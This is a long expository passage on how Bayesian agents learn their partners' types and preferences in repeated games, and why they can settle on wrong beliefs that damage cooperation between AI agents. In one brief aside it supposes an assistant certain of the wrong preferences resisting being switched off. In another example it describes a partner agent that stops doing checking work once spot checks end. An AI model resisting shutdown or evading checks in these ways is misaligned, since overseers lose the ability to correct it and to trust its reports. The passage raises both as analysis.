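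Whether the two agents end up cooperating or defecting depends on their priors. Suppose each agent thinks its partner must be playing either always defect or grim trigger, and the discount factor is 0.9. Opening with cooperation then earns 1 point less than opening with defection if the partner always defects, and 16 points more if the partner plays grim trigger. An agent should therefore cooperate if it gives grim trigger more than a one in 17 chance. Two agents that put the chance at 10% will cooperate forever, while two that put it at 5% will defect forever. In the second pair, each agent correctly concludes that the other always defects. Yet both would have cooperated, and been better off, if they had started with a slightly higher probability on grim trigger.

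Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks this arrangement. After defecting against a tit-for-tat player, for example, an agent can do best by making the first cooperative move, and no strategy on the list does that. Adding the missing best response also lengthens the other agent's list, so that agent's best response can change, and the new one may be missing too. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop and conclude that, to avoid it, the list must already contain the best responses to itself.

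Several economists proved that many natural lists cannot meet this condition. The best known of these results is John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). According to the summary in Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), players often cannot both keep a grain of truth and play a best response after every possible history, because the strategies they can learn may not overlap with the optimal ones. Leike and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of computing power. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

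Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) is more directly relevant to preferences, because its players don't know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young found games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on its prediction, the opponent sees the action and may respond by changing its own behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

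These results threaten cooperation less than they might appear to. Kang describes later work by Thomas Norman (2022), who required players to predict and respond well only along the path of play they actually follow. Under this requirement, the impossibility holds only in games where every player does worse by letting its opponent foresee its action than it could guarantee by being unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The prisoner's dilemma is not in this class, because a player that openly defects earns 1 point, which is also the lowest score its opponent can hold it to.

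### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues built a very large class of strategies that avoids the loop. It contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out and the best responses to beliefs over the class. Their main tool is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the same device. For example, a program can use the oracle to check whether another program will output 1 with a probability above one half.

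Questions like this normally lead to paradox. A program could query an oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other, making any definite answer false. The reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it gives each answer half the time, the program gives each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, an agent can compute a best response to its beliefs about other agents that use the oracle. The agent's strategy is then also a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the class that the other agents consider.

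*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, corrects and extends this result. The group, which includes two of the 2016 paper's three authors, writes that the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on games that the players don't know. The new version covers that problem too, so Bayesian players with beliefs over the class converge to ε-Nash equilibria in known repeated games.

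The result proves that mutual prediction is consistent in principle, but nobody could build the agents it describes. A computer can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but it can never compute how large the remaining error is. The players must also share the same oracle, which makes their beliefs about each other consistent from the start. Agents from different developers would not share one. Even agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can still end up in the mutual defection described above.

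### Dogmatic priors

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs, which limits how badly false beliefs can mislead them. An agent that must also learn its payoffs can get stuck in play that does not resemble any Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues show this with a "dogmatic prior", which makes an agent almost certain that departing from its present strategy would lead to "hell", a state in which it never earns anything again. The agent therefore keeps to that strategy unless it already expects to earn very little from it.

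In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first agent, which wins when the coins match, repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. If the other agent kept playing the same way, either could win every round, the first by always showing heads and the second by showing the opposite of the first agent's sequence.

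It doesn't take an extreme belief to prevent this. Suppose the second agent believes with probability h that any change leads to hell. Even if it would otherwise win every round after a change, changing would give it an average of only 1 − h per round, compared with the one third it already gets, so it will never change if h is more than two thirds. The first agent has more to lose, so for it, any h above one third is enough. No observation lowers h, because until an agent departs from its strategy, it sees the same results whether or not there is a hell.

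Both agents play optimally given their beliefs, give the true state of affairs some positive probability, and make accurate predictions for the moves they make. But they never reach the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, in which both players choose at random and each wins half the time. The favour-trading agent stopped making offers because they had gone badly, whereas a dogmatic agent can avoid the decisive action from the start.

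### How Thompson sampling escapes

An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability. It follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a stretch of rounds, then updates its beliefs and draws again.

Suppose an agent assigns a 90% probability to hell, the hypothesis that departing from its current strategy leads to harm. A Bayes-optimal agent with this belief may never depart. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws the harmless hypothesis 10% of the time, and then departs as if there were no danger. If there is no hell, the agent learns this from its first departure. The probability that it still hasn't departed after 50 draws is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

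The general argument starts from the martingale bound in the previous section, which shows that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, whatever the agent does. The agent will therefore draw the true hypothesis repeatedly, and each time it will play the best strategy. Any wrong hypothesis that predicts different results for that strategy will lose probability.

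If a wrong hypothesis keeps a substantial probability, the agent will also keep drawing it and playing the strategy it recommends. The hypothesis will again lose probability if the results differ from its predictions. It can therefore survive only if it correctly predicts the results of both the truly best strategy and the one it recommends.

The last step compares the two strategies. According to the surviving hypothesis, the strategy it recommends pays at least as much as the truly best one. Since it is right about what both of them pay, this must be true. The agent can therefore go on holding false beliefs, but only ones that no longer cost it anything noticeable. (By the same reasoning, the favour-trading agent would keep making occasional offers and would eventually recognise a reciprocator.)

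Leike and colleagues apply an earlier proof of this property to their class of strategies. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over that class, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable environment, for any ε > 0. The agents do not need to know the game beforehand. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it covers only situations that the agents reach. Leike and colleagues note that the agents generally do not learn how others would respond in situations that never arise.

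The guarantee also does not favour cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so two agents that end up there still satisfy the guarantee. Thompson sampling can cause this outcome. Suppose an agent is cooperating with a partner that plays grim trigger. The agent may eventually sample the hypothesis that its partner cooperates unconditionally. Defecting is the best strategy under that hypothesis, but a single defection permanently ends the cooperation.

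The partner's turn to permanent defection does not count against the agent, because the standard compares its strategy with the best one available from its present position, which is now to defect. The same would be true of an agent that tested whether an action led to hell and found that it did. Thompson sampling removes the errors that come from too little exploration, but it does so by taking risks that a cautious agent would have been right to avoid in some environments.

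### Agents that predict themselves

In the results so far, each agent treats its own choice as independent of its partner's simultaneous choice. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their "embedded" agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about which universe it is in. An agent that finds itself cooperating therefore has reason to expect cooperation from a partner that may be running the same program.

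The main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. An agent that takes its partner's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting earns more against either choice. An embedded agent that knows about the copy reasons that the two choices will match, so it compares 2 points with 1 and cooperates.

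An agent that is unsure whether its partner is a copy has to weigh the two possibilities. A short calculation with the same payoffs shows how. Let s be the probability that the partner is a copy and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the partner cooperates with some probability q, whatever the agent does. Suppose also that the agent's choice tells it nothing about whether the partner is a copy. The expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting are then

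$$U(C)=2\,[\,s+(1-s)\,q\,],\qquad U(D)=1+2\,(1-s)\,q$$

The terms with q cancel, so the agent should cooperate if s is above one half. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the threshold depends on q and lies between one third and one half.

The weight on similarity can also get stuck. Suppose two agents are copies, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner is a copy and a 60% chance that its partner always defects. If they consider only the current round, they expect 0.8 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both defect. A copy and a constant defector would both have defected, so neither agent learns anything and the probability stays at 40%. If they had started at 60%, both would have cooperated in the first round, and each would have learned that its partner was not a constant defector. Only misplaced distrust can last, as in the favour game, because an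 agent that mistook a constant defector for a copy would also find out in the first round.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a reasonable prior should contain some belief in similarity. A prior that favours universes with short descriptions will favour those where agents resemble each other, because one description can then cover several agents. They prove that a standard prior of this kind always links an agent's own strategy to its environment. But this does not guarantee a weight above the threshold or imply that such agents will generally cooperate.

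They also prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, showing that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others, and its experience does not contradict those beliefs.

This kind of equilibrium rules out very little, because agents see the results of only the actions they take. An agent may cooperate because it believes that if it defected, its partner would turn out to have defected too. Another may defect because it expects its partner to defect either way. Two agents could even take turns exploiting each other if both believed that any departure from the pattern would coincide with the partner defecting from that round on. With the payoffs of the twin game, this pattern earns each agent an average of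 1.5 points a round, and they will keep to it if their discount factors are above one half. More generally, suitable beliefs can support any pattern that always leaves each agent better off than it would be if every departure met with the worst possible response. Predicting what embedded agents will do therefore requires knowing their priors, not just that they are rational.

### Language models as posterior samplers

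Kang argues that today's language models can reach Nash equilibrium without special training. He notes that they choose words at random from a distribution, while the players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem calculate the best action. He proposes that a model does something closer to Thompson sampling, in which it picks one guess about its opponent's strategy, with probability proportional to the guess's plausibility, and responds to that guess. He calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs in a Bayesian way and its play eventually comes close to a best response to those beliefs.

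An agent loses less payoff from sampling as it grows more certain. Kang proves that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from responding to a single guess is at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. With two candidate strategies at 90% and 10%, this bound is 0.18, and it approaches zero as one candidate approaches certainty. He then shows that if every player comes to play nearly optimally in this way and to predict accurately, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium along the path they follow. He extends the result to players that must learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.

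The theorem assumes that the game lies outside the class that includes matching pennies. It also assumes that each agent chooses from a finite set of opponent strategies that contains the true one, and that the agent's posterior concentrates, as play goes on, on strategies equivalent to the true one for every plan the agent might adopt.

This last assumption excludes much of the problem of premature convergence. A partner that always defects and a partner that would respond to cooperation behave identically while both sides defect, but they are not equivalent, because a plan to cooperate would earn different amounts against them. Agents stuck at 5% would therefore violate the assumption. Posterior sampling makes getting stuck less likely, since the agent sometimes acts as if its partner would respond to cooperation. But Kang assumes that the posterior concentrates rather than deriving this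 from the sampling. In his own experiments, he meets the condition by choosing a menu of deterministic strategies that leaves out hard-to-distinguish duplicates.

Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, play each other in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, from Akata and colleagues, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own. In the third, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a menu, and a search procedure simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best. He ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

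When any equilibrium behaviour counted as success, all three procedures scored 100% in all five games, except that direct choice scored 0% in a game about a seller who can hide poor quality. But this measure counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as success in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang's theory also implies that an agent that looks only one round ahead should settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

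When only a particular cooperative pattern counted, the third procedure scored between 99.5% and 100%, and the other two scored 0% in every game. Kang had described the pattern in the prompt and told the model that its opponent might well follow it. When the models also had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the third procedure scored between 73% and 79%, direct choice at most 10%, and predicting one move ahead at most 15%.

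The prompt supplied the favourable belief that an agent stuck in mutual defection lacks, so these results do not show that language models learn to trust each other. Kang presents the second experiment as a test of whether the model can carry out a cooperative strategy once it has such beliefs. In the successful procedure, the search did the planning and the model guessed its opponent's strategy. The opponent was always another copy of the same model with the same prompt and the same menu, which makes a grain of truth much easier to secure than it would be between agents from different developers. The results from the two simpler procedures are more worrying, since they did not keep up the cooperative pattern even with an explicit suggestion that the partner might cooperate.

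## Confidence in the wrong preferences

An agent that stops making offers goes wrong because it runs out of evidence, but an agent with plenty of evidence can also go wrong. If its list of possible types leaves out the partner's real type, or if it is mistaken about how each type behaves, further evidence can make it increasingly certain of a false belief.

### Berk's theorem

Suppose the agent's job requires it to make an offer every day, so it never runs out of evidence. Its list contains the usual two types, a reciprocator that returns 90% of favours and a selfish type that returns 10%. The real partner is a third type that returns 60% of favours, at random. Out of 50 offers, it returns about 30 and refuses about 20. Each return multiplies the odds of a reciprocator by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9, so the odds become 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion to one. The agent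 is now practically certain that its partner returns 90% of favours, and more offers will strengthen this belief.

The reciprocator wins because its predictions are closer to the truth than the selfish type's. The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_o P(o)\log\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

Here P(o) is how often a reply really occurs and Q(o) is how often the type predicts it. The divergence D is the average amount by which each reply would raise the log odds of the true process against the type, if the true process were on the list. D is zero only if the type's predictions are exactly right. For the partner that returns 60% of favours, D is 0.31 for the reciprocator and 0.75 for the selfish type, so the log odds between the two types shift towards the reciprocator by an average of 0.44 per offer.

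Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions all of the posterior probability ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much larger families of hypotheses. Both results hold even when the smallest divergence is large, so all of the probability can end up on a hypothesis that is far from the truth because the others are worse.

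When several hypotheses tie for closest, the posterior may never settle. If the partner returns exactly half of its favours, the reciprocator and the selfish type are equally wrong, and the log odds between them follow a random walk. After 100 offers they are typically about eight replies' worth of evidence away from even, which is odds of 43 million to one. The agent is then nearly certain of one type, chosen by chance, and will later switch to the other. Berk showed by example that a posterior can fail to converge in this way, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which it does converge on a single hypothesis.

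### A missing type

Mistaking the 60% partner for a reciprocator does little harm, because making offers is the right choice with either. But acting on the closest type can also lead to bad choices, because the divergence measures how well a type predicts, not how much harm its errors do.

Suppose one favour in 20 is large, with payoffs 50 times the usual size. The partner returns 90% of small favours and 10% of large ones, but none of the types the agent considers treats the two differently. Over 20 offers, the small favours multiply the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by about 9^15 on average, and the large one divides them by less than 9. The agent becomes certain that the partner is a reciprocator and offers everything. It gains about 25 points on the small favours and loses 55 on the large one, so it does worse than if it had made no offers. The best policy would have been to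 offer only small favours.

Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which an agent never completes its task because its list of possible types omits its partner's. The agent has to choose the same move as its partner once. The partner plays left, right, left, right, but the only type on the agent's list plays right, left, right, left. The agent therefore picks the wrong side every time, always expecting to finish with its next move. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list "critical".

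Other wrong lists are harmless. Suppose the list contains one type that always plays right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts the partner correctly only about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second round, and the agent finishes the task in that round. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that cares only about finishing. They prove that it is as likely to finish as an agent that knows the true types, provided that the list is not critical and the agent chooses only actions that the informed agent might also choose. They give a stricter condition under which it is also as likely to finish by any given deadline. Designers can check this condition with existing software, but only if they already know the partner's true type.

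A type combines preferences with behaviour, so a list of types can contain the right preferences and still be wrong. Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, study an agent that is mistaken only about timing. Each outcome depends on an action the agent took some time ago, but the agent attributes it to an action taken at a different time. The agent gives the true effects of its actions some prior probability, and every action is informative. If the agent settles on one action, that action must be the best one, because the timing error doesn't matter when the actions are all the same. But when the agent switches, it attributes results to the wrong action, which can keep its belief in the true effects low and cause more switching. Li and Pei prove that in some cases the agent takes its best action in an arbitrarily small share of periods. With correct timing, it would eventually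 take that action all the time.

The same mistake would mislead the favour-trading agent if its partner responded to each move a day late. If the agent made a single offer after a few days without any, a reciprocator would usually defect that day, which the agent would consider nine times as likely from a selfish partner as from a reciprocator. The reciprocator would return the favour the next day, when the agent was offering nothing, and the agent would dismiss it as a slip that either type could have made. Each such test would make the agent more certain that the reciprocator was selfish. The agent would need to make three offers in a row to end up with a better opinion of its partner than it started with.

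One remedy is to add to the list a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch, for example by counting its moves. Albrecht and colleagues point out that as this model becomes accurate, the posterior shifts towards it, and a critical list stops being critical. However, the agent learns more slowly, and it learns an action model, from which it may not be able to infer what the partner wants.

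The agent can also test whether any type on its list fits. Posterior probabilities can't show this, because they only compare the types with each other. Suppose the 60% partner has returned 12 favours out of 20. The agent's odds that the partner is a reciprocator are then 6,561 to one. But a reciprocator would return 12 or fewer only about one time in 2,400, which is a good reason to doubt the whole list.

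The calculation is harder when a hypothesis predicts different moves after different histories. Albrecht and colleagues describe a general test, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first published in 2015. In each round, the agent uses its hypothesis and the real history so far to draw an imaginary move. It scores how well the real and imaginary moves fit the hypothesis. It then draws many more imaginary sequences to estimate how much such scores differ when the hypothesis is true. If the difference between the real and imaginary moves' scores is too large to be plausibly due to chance, the agent rejects the hypothesis.

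In simulations with partners that moved at random according to a fixed schedule of probabilities, the test was almost always right with most scoring rules. With partners that adapted to the agent's moves, it usually kept true hypotheses but often failed to reject false ones. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the test uses only evidence from the agent's ordinary play, so it misses errors about situations that never come up. The test did better when the agent moved at random, but it still missed many errors about partners controlled by small neural networks. Because it relies on evidence from ordinary play, the test would not help the agent that gave up on a reciprocator after one late message.

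Rejecting a hypothesis also leaves the agent without a replacement. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it could try a new list of hypotheses or fall back on a "maximin" strategy, which maximizes the payoff it can guarantee whatever its partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin strategy is to defect, so an agent that fell back on it after correctly concluding that it did not understand its partner would stop cooperating.

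### Underestimated noise

Now suppose the partner is a reciprocator and the list includes that type, but the agent thinks partners slip one time in a hundred when they really slip one time in ten. A single defection then has a likelihood ratio of 99 (0.99/0.01) against reciprocity, and lowers the agent's belief in it from 0.5 to 0.01. With the true slip rate, the belief would fall only to 0.1.

An agent that has to keep making offers soon recovers, because each returned favour also multiplies the odds by 99. The mistake matters more if the agent is free to stop. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the correct slip rate, the agent stops when refusals outnumber returns by two, and it wrongly gives up on one reciprocator in 81. If it assumes a slip rate of 1%, its stopping threshold is a belief of 0.026. Its belief is already below this after one slip, so it stops as soon as refusals outnumber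 returns by one. It then wrongly gives up on one reciprocator in nine, though it estimates that risk at one in 99.

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to this agent because its likelihoods are wrong. An offer to the reciprocator now multiplies the agent's odds that the reciprocator is selfish by an average of 0.1 × 99 + 0.9/99, or about 9.9, compared with 1 when the slip rate was correct.

The agent could assume more noise, but it would learn more slowly. If it assumed a slip rate of 30%, each reply would move its log odds only about 40% as far as at 10%.

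A more flexible approach is to infer the amount of noise along with the preferences. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this with a robot arm that carried a cup to a table. The robot's hypotheses were different weightings θ of three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Each weighting gives any movement x a cost, and the robot assumes that people choose low-cost movements with higher probability:

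$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}$$

The parameter β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the cost. If β is very large, the person almost always picks the movement with the lowest cost. If β is 0, the person moves at random, and their movements give no information about θ. Robots usually treat β as fixed, so they have to explain everything the person does by some weighting of the features they know. Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer β as well, so it can conclude that none of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour.

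The robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table. From a real person's less exact demonstration, it still inferred the right weights, but with a lower β. In the third demonstration, the person kept the cup away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Its belief then spread almost evenly over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β.

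In another example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's orientation either. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly inferred a preference about distance from the table and began to move erratically. When it estimated β, it mostly avoided this mistake.

The same idea works in the favour game. Suppose the agent considers two slip rates equally likely, 10% and 50%, and its partner returns 10 favours out of 20. This record is about 27,000 times more probable at the 50% rate, and at that rate both types behave identically, so the agent's belief about its partner's type stays close to 50%. An agent that had assumed a 10% slip rate would also hold a belief of 50% after this record. Two more returns would raise its belief to 99%, but would hardly change the belief of the agent that considers both rates.

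An agent that infers noise becomes cautious, but it does not learn what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues' robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright. It could stop and ask for clarification, or it could ignore the correction, which would frustrate a person who had a good reason for it. The exact calculation was also impractical, so for demonstrations the robot compared each movement with 1,500 sampled alternatives, and for live corrections it had to estimate β separately with a faster approximation.

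A more fundamental limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that a robot may explain behaviour fairly well with the features it has and attribute the remaining mismatch to noise. This becomes more likely as its list of hypotheses grows, since a large list usually contains something that fits. Suppose the partner that returns small favours and refuses large ones received equal numbers of each. It would return half of them. If the agent didn't track the size of favours, it would conclude that its partner was acting at random, even though the partner was quite predictable.

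### Repeated evidence

Bayesian agents usually multiply the likelihoods of separate observations, which assumes that, for a given type, one slip doesn't make another more likely. This assumption fails if several observations have the same cause. Suppose an agent sends a reciprocator five requests on a day when the reciprocator's message service is down, and all five go unanswered. The agent counts five refusals and puts the odds of selfishness at 9 to the power of 5, or 59,049 to one. Since one fault explains all five, the odds should be nearer nine to one.

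Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that people depart from rational behaviour systematically, for example through forgetfulness or inconsistency over time. A method that assumes random errors will mistake a repeated bad choice for a preference. If a person books an expensive train every week because the booking site lists it first, an assistant that treats each booking as a separate choice will soon be sure that the person likes expensive trains.

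A simple correction is to temper the likelihoods, which means raising each to a power between 0 and 1. This multiplies each observation's contribution to the log odds by that power. With a power of one fifth, the five unanswered requests count as one, and the odds of selfishness are nine to one. But the agent also needs five times as many independent replies to reach the same confidence. A designer who does not know how often evidence repeats can't choose the right power.

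Tempering also doesn't fix a list that lacks the true type. If the power is constant, it shrinks every change in the log odds by the same proportion, so the agent still ends up just as certain of the same wrong type. With a power of one fifth, the agent needs 250 offers instead of 50 to reach odds of 3.5 billion to one that the 60% partner is a reciprocator.

The independence assumption can also fail between partners. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent with two partners who each play A half the time and B half the time, but never make the same move at once. An agent that tracks them separately gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance, although two of them never occur. Tracking combinations solves this, but their number grows quickly. With five partners and ten possible types each, the agent needs 100,000 probabilities instead of 50.

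### Changing preferences

A partner that was a reciprocator last month may not be one today. Its owner may have given it new instructions, or its circumstances may have changed. An agent that assumes a partner's type is fixed treats old replies as evidence about the present partner, so a long record of good behavior makes the agent slower to recognize a change.

Suppose the partner returns 20 favours in a row and then turns selfish. Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 9, so the agent needs about 20 defections to get back to even odds. Until then it keeps making offers and loses 1.1 points on each, on average.

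The agent can adapt faster if it gradually forgets old evidence. Suppose it multiplies its old log odds by 0.8 each round before adding the new evidence. If each reply counts as one unit, 20 returned favours bring the log odds to 4.94 units instead of 20. Four successive defections then lower them to 2.95, 1.36, 0.09 and −0.93, so after the fourth the agent thinks its partner is probably selfish.

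The drawback of forgetting is that the agent remains vulnerable to noise no matter how long it has known its partner. Its log odds can never exceed five units, so four slips in a row will always make it distrust a reciprocator. With a 10% slip rate, this happens about once in 11,000 offers. Faster forgetting makes this worse. If the agent multiplied its old log odds by 0.5, two slips in a row would be enough, which happens about once in 110 offers.

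Forgetting also affects incomplete learning, because old distrust fades even when no new evidence arrives. If the myopic agent that gives up after one refusal multiplies its log odds by 0.8 each day, its belief in reciprocity rises back above the 0.458 threshold after 12 days without offers, and it makes another offer. If the partner is a reciprocator, cooperation can start again. If the partner is selfish, the agent makes a wasted offer about every 13 days and loses less than a tenth of a point per day. Forgetting produces some of the exploration that the myopic agent would otherwise lack, but its timing depends on the rate of forgetting, not on the value of the information.

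Albrecht and colleagues study a different method, the "sum posterior", for partners that change type at random. Suppose a partner switches randomly between a type that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both moves have occurred, a standard Bayesian agent has ruled out both types, so its posterior is undefined. For each type, the sum posterior adds the probabilities that the type gave to the observed moves, whereas the standard method multiplies them. In this example, the sum posterior correctly learns how often the partner has each type.

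However, the sum posterior can be wrong about a partner that never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the list contains that type and one that tosses a coin to choose between A and B. After 100 rounds, the true type has a score of 100 and the coin-tosser has 50, so the agent gives them probabilities of two thirds and one third. These probabilities stay the same however long the game lasts. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the method finds the right probabilities if, on average, the types eventually stop choosing the same moves and stop choosing at random. The types in the favour game never stop slipping, so they don't meet this condition. In the long run, an agent using the sum posterior there would be at most about 82% sure of a real reciprocator.

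Partners also change because they are learning about the agent, so a mistake that the agent quickly corrects can still have lasting effects. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested ten ways of setting an agent's prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two possible moves each. The agent's list had ten types and always included the true one. The agent often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20, but the prior affected its payoffs even in games that lasted 10,000 rounds.

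Albrecht and colleagues explain that the prior affects the agent's first moves, which affect how the partner behaves and so the whole course of the game. An agent that plans far enough ahead can sometimes repair a bad start, but planning further ahead can also increase the prior's influence, because it reveals differences between types that would only matter later. Priors favouring types the agent could profit from tended to raise its own payoffs, while priors favouring types that would do well themselves tended to raise the partner's payoffs and the total. The 10,000-round games did not include the prisoner's dilemma, because the learning partners would always have defected in it.

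### Why preferences are harder to learn than behaviour

An agent can predict its partner perfectly without knowing the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two types that both cooperate as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type has a 10% chance of switching to permanent defection and the other has a 50% chance. If the agent starts with even odds on the two types, defects once and sees the partner switch, the odds become five to one in favor of the less forgiving type. Both types now defect forever, so the agent can predict every later move, but those moves can't change the odds.

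That agent could have learned more if it had been able to repeat the experiment with a similar partner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same ones.

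A partner that refuses to do any favours may want to keep its resources and act sensibly to do so. It may want to reciprocate but always do the opposite of what would achieve this. Or it may want nothing in particular and refuse out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

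All these explanations predict the same action in every situation, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. An agent that has stopped learning in the favour game can start again by making an offer, but no offer will distinguish a partner that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always acts against its own wishes.

Most people would reject the second explanation as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior favouring simple explanations does not rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Reversing the sign of both in a realistic description of a person takes only a few extra instructions, so the original and reversed descriptions are about equally simple. Explanations that ignore the person's real motives can be even simpler. For example, defining the reward as 1 for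 whatever the person does and 0 for anything else takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is likely to be longer because it also has to describe human biases.

This part of the argument is not fully formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their conclusion holds for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

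An agent with no further assumptions can make very large mistakes, where the size of a mistake is the difference between what the agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the agent does on a person's behalf, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the agent's mistake is at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions", which define what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. One might assume, for instance, that people usually know what they want and that choices they later regret were errors. People often agree when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many such assumptions. But if a designer builds in a false one, the agent can never discover the error from the person's behaviour.

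How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. A trading agent that wants only its own points needs to know how its partner will respond, and all the explanations agree about that. An assistant has to know what the person wants, because it will act in situations where the person would have acted differently or not at all. (If it is certain of the wrong preferences, it may also see no reason to let the person switch it off.)

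A partner may also mislead the agent on purpose. A selfish partner can return small favours to receive a large one that it doesn't return. Suppose the agent's list includes this type, with a prior probability of 10%, alongside a reciprocator that returns small favours at the same rate. A hundred returned small favours would leave the probability that the partner is selfish at 10%. The agent can tell the two types apart only by offering a favour large enough that a selfish partner would want to keep it. The agent can limit its losses by raising the stakes gradually, but a patient partner can wait for the largest favour.

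A partner can also take advantage of a known error in the agent's model. Li and Pei analyse a policy-maker who wants to introduce a reform that may be bad for the public. The public can block the reform, but it is wrong about how long policies take to have an effect. While the public is pessimistic about the reform, the policy-maker proposes it about half the time, because frequent switching causes the most misattribution. Once the public becomes optimistic, the policy-maker proposes it more often. The public accepts nearly all of these later proposals, even if the reform makes the public worse off.

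## Effects on cooperation between AI agents

An agent that settles too early on what its partner wants can damage cooperation in three ways. It can refuse to cooperate with a willing partner, keep trusting a partner that exploits it, or adopt a way of working together that clashes with its partner's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, when an agent refuses to cooperate with a willing reciprocator, each of them loses 2 points a round, possibly forever. The damage can continue even after the agent corrects its mistake, because a partner that has received nothing for weeks has been forming its own model of the agent and may ignore the first offer.

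Misplaced trust usually corrects itself, but it can last if detecting the exploitation takes extra work. Suppose an agent pays a partner to check records for errors and can find out whether the partner did the work only by redoing some of it. After a few spot checks turn up no problems, the agent stops doing them. A partner that was honest only because of the spot checks can now return the records unread, and its reports will look the same as before.

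Conflicting conventions can hurt agents even when they have the same goals. If one delivery robot has learned to pass others on the left and another has learned to pass on the right, they will block each other in a corridor. This can happen even if each robot was right about every robot it had met before.

### The cost of testing a cooperative partner

More testing would reduce all three harms, but cooperation often depends on partners not testing each other. An agent tests a partner it distrusts by making an offer, and it bears the loss itself if the offer fails. But to test a partner that has always cooperated, the agent has to defect against it.

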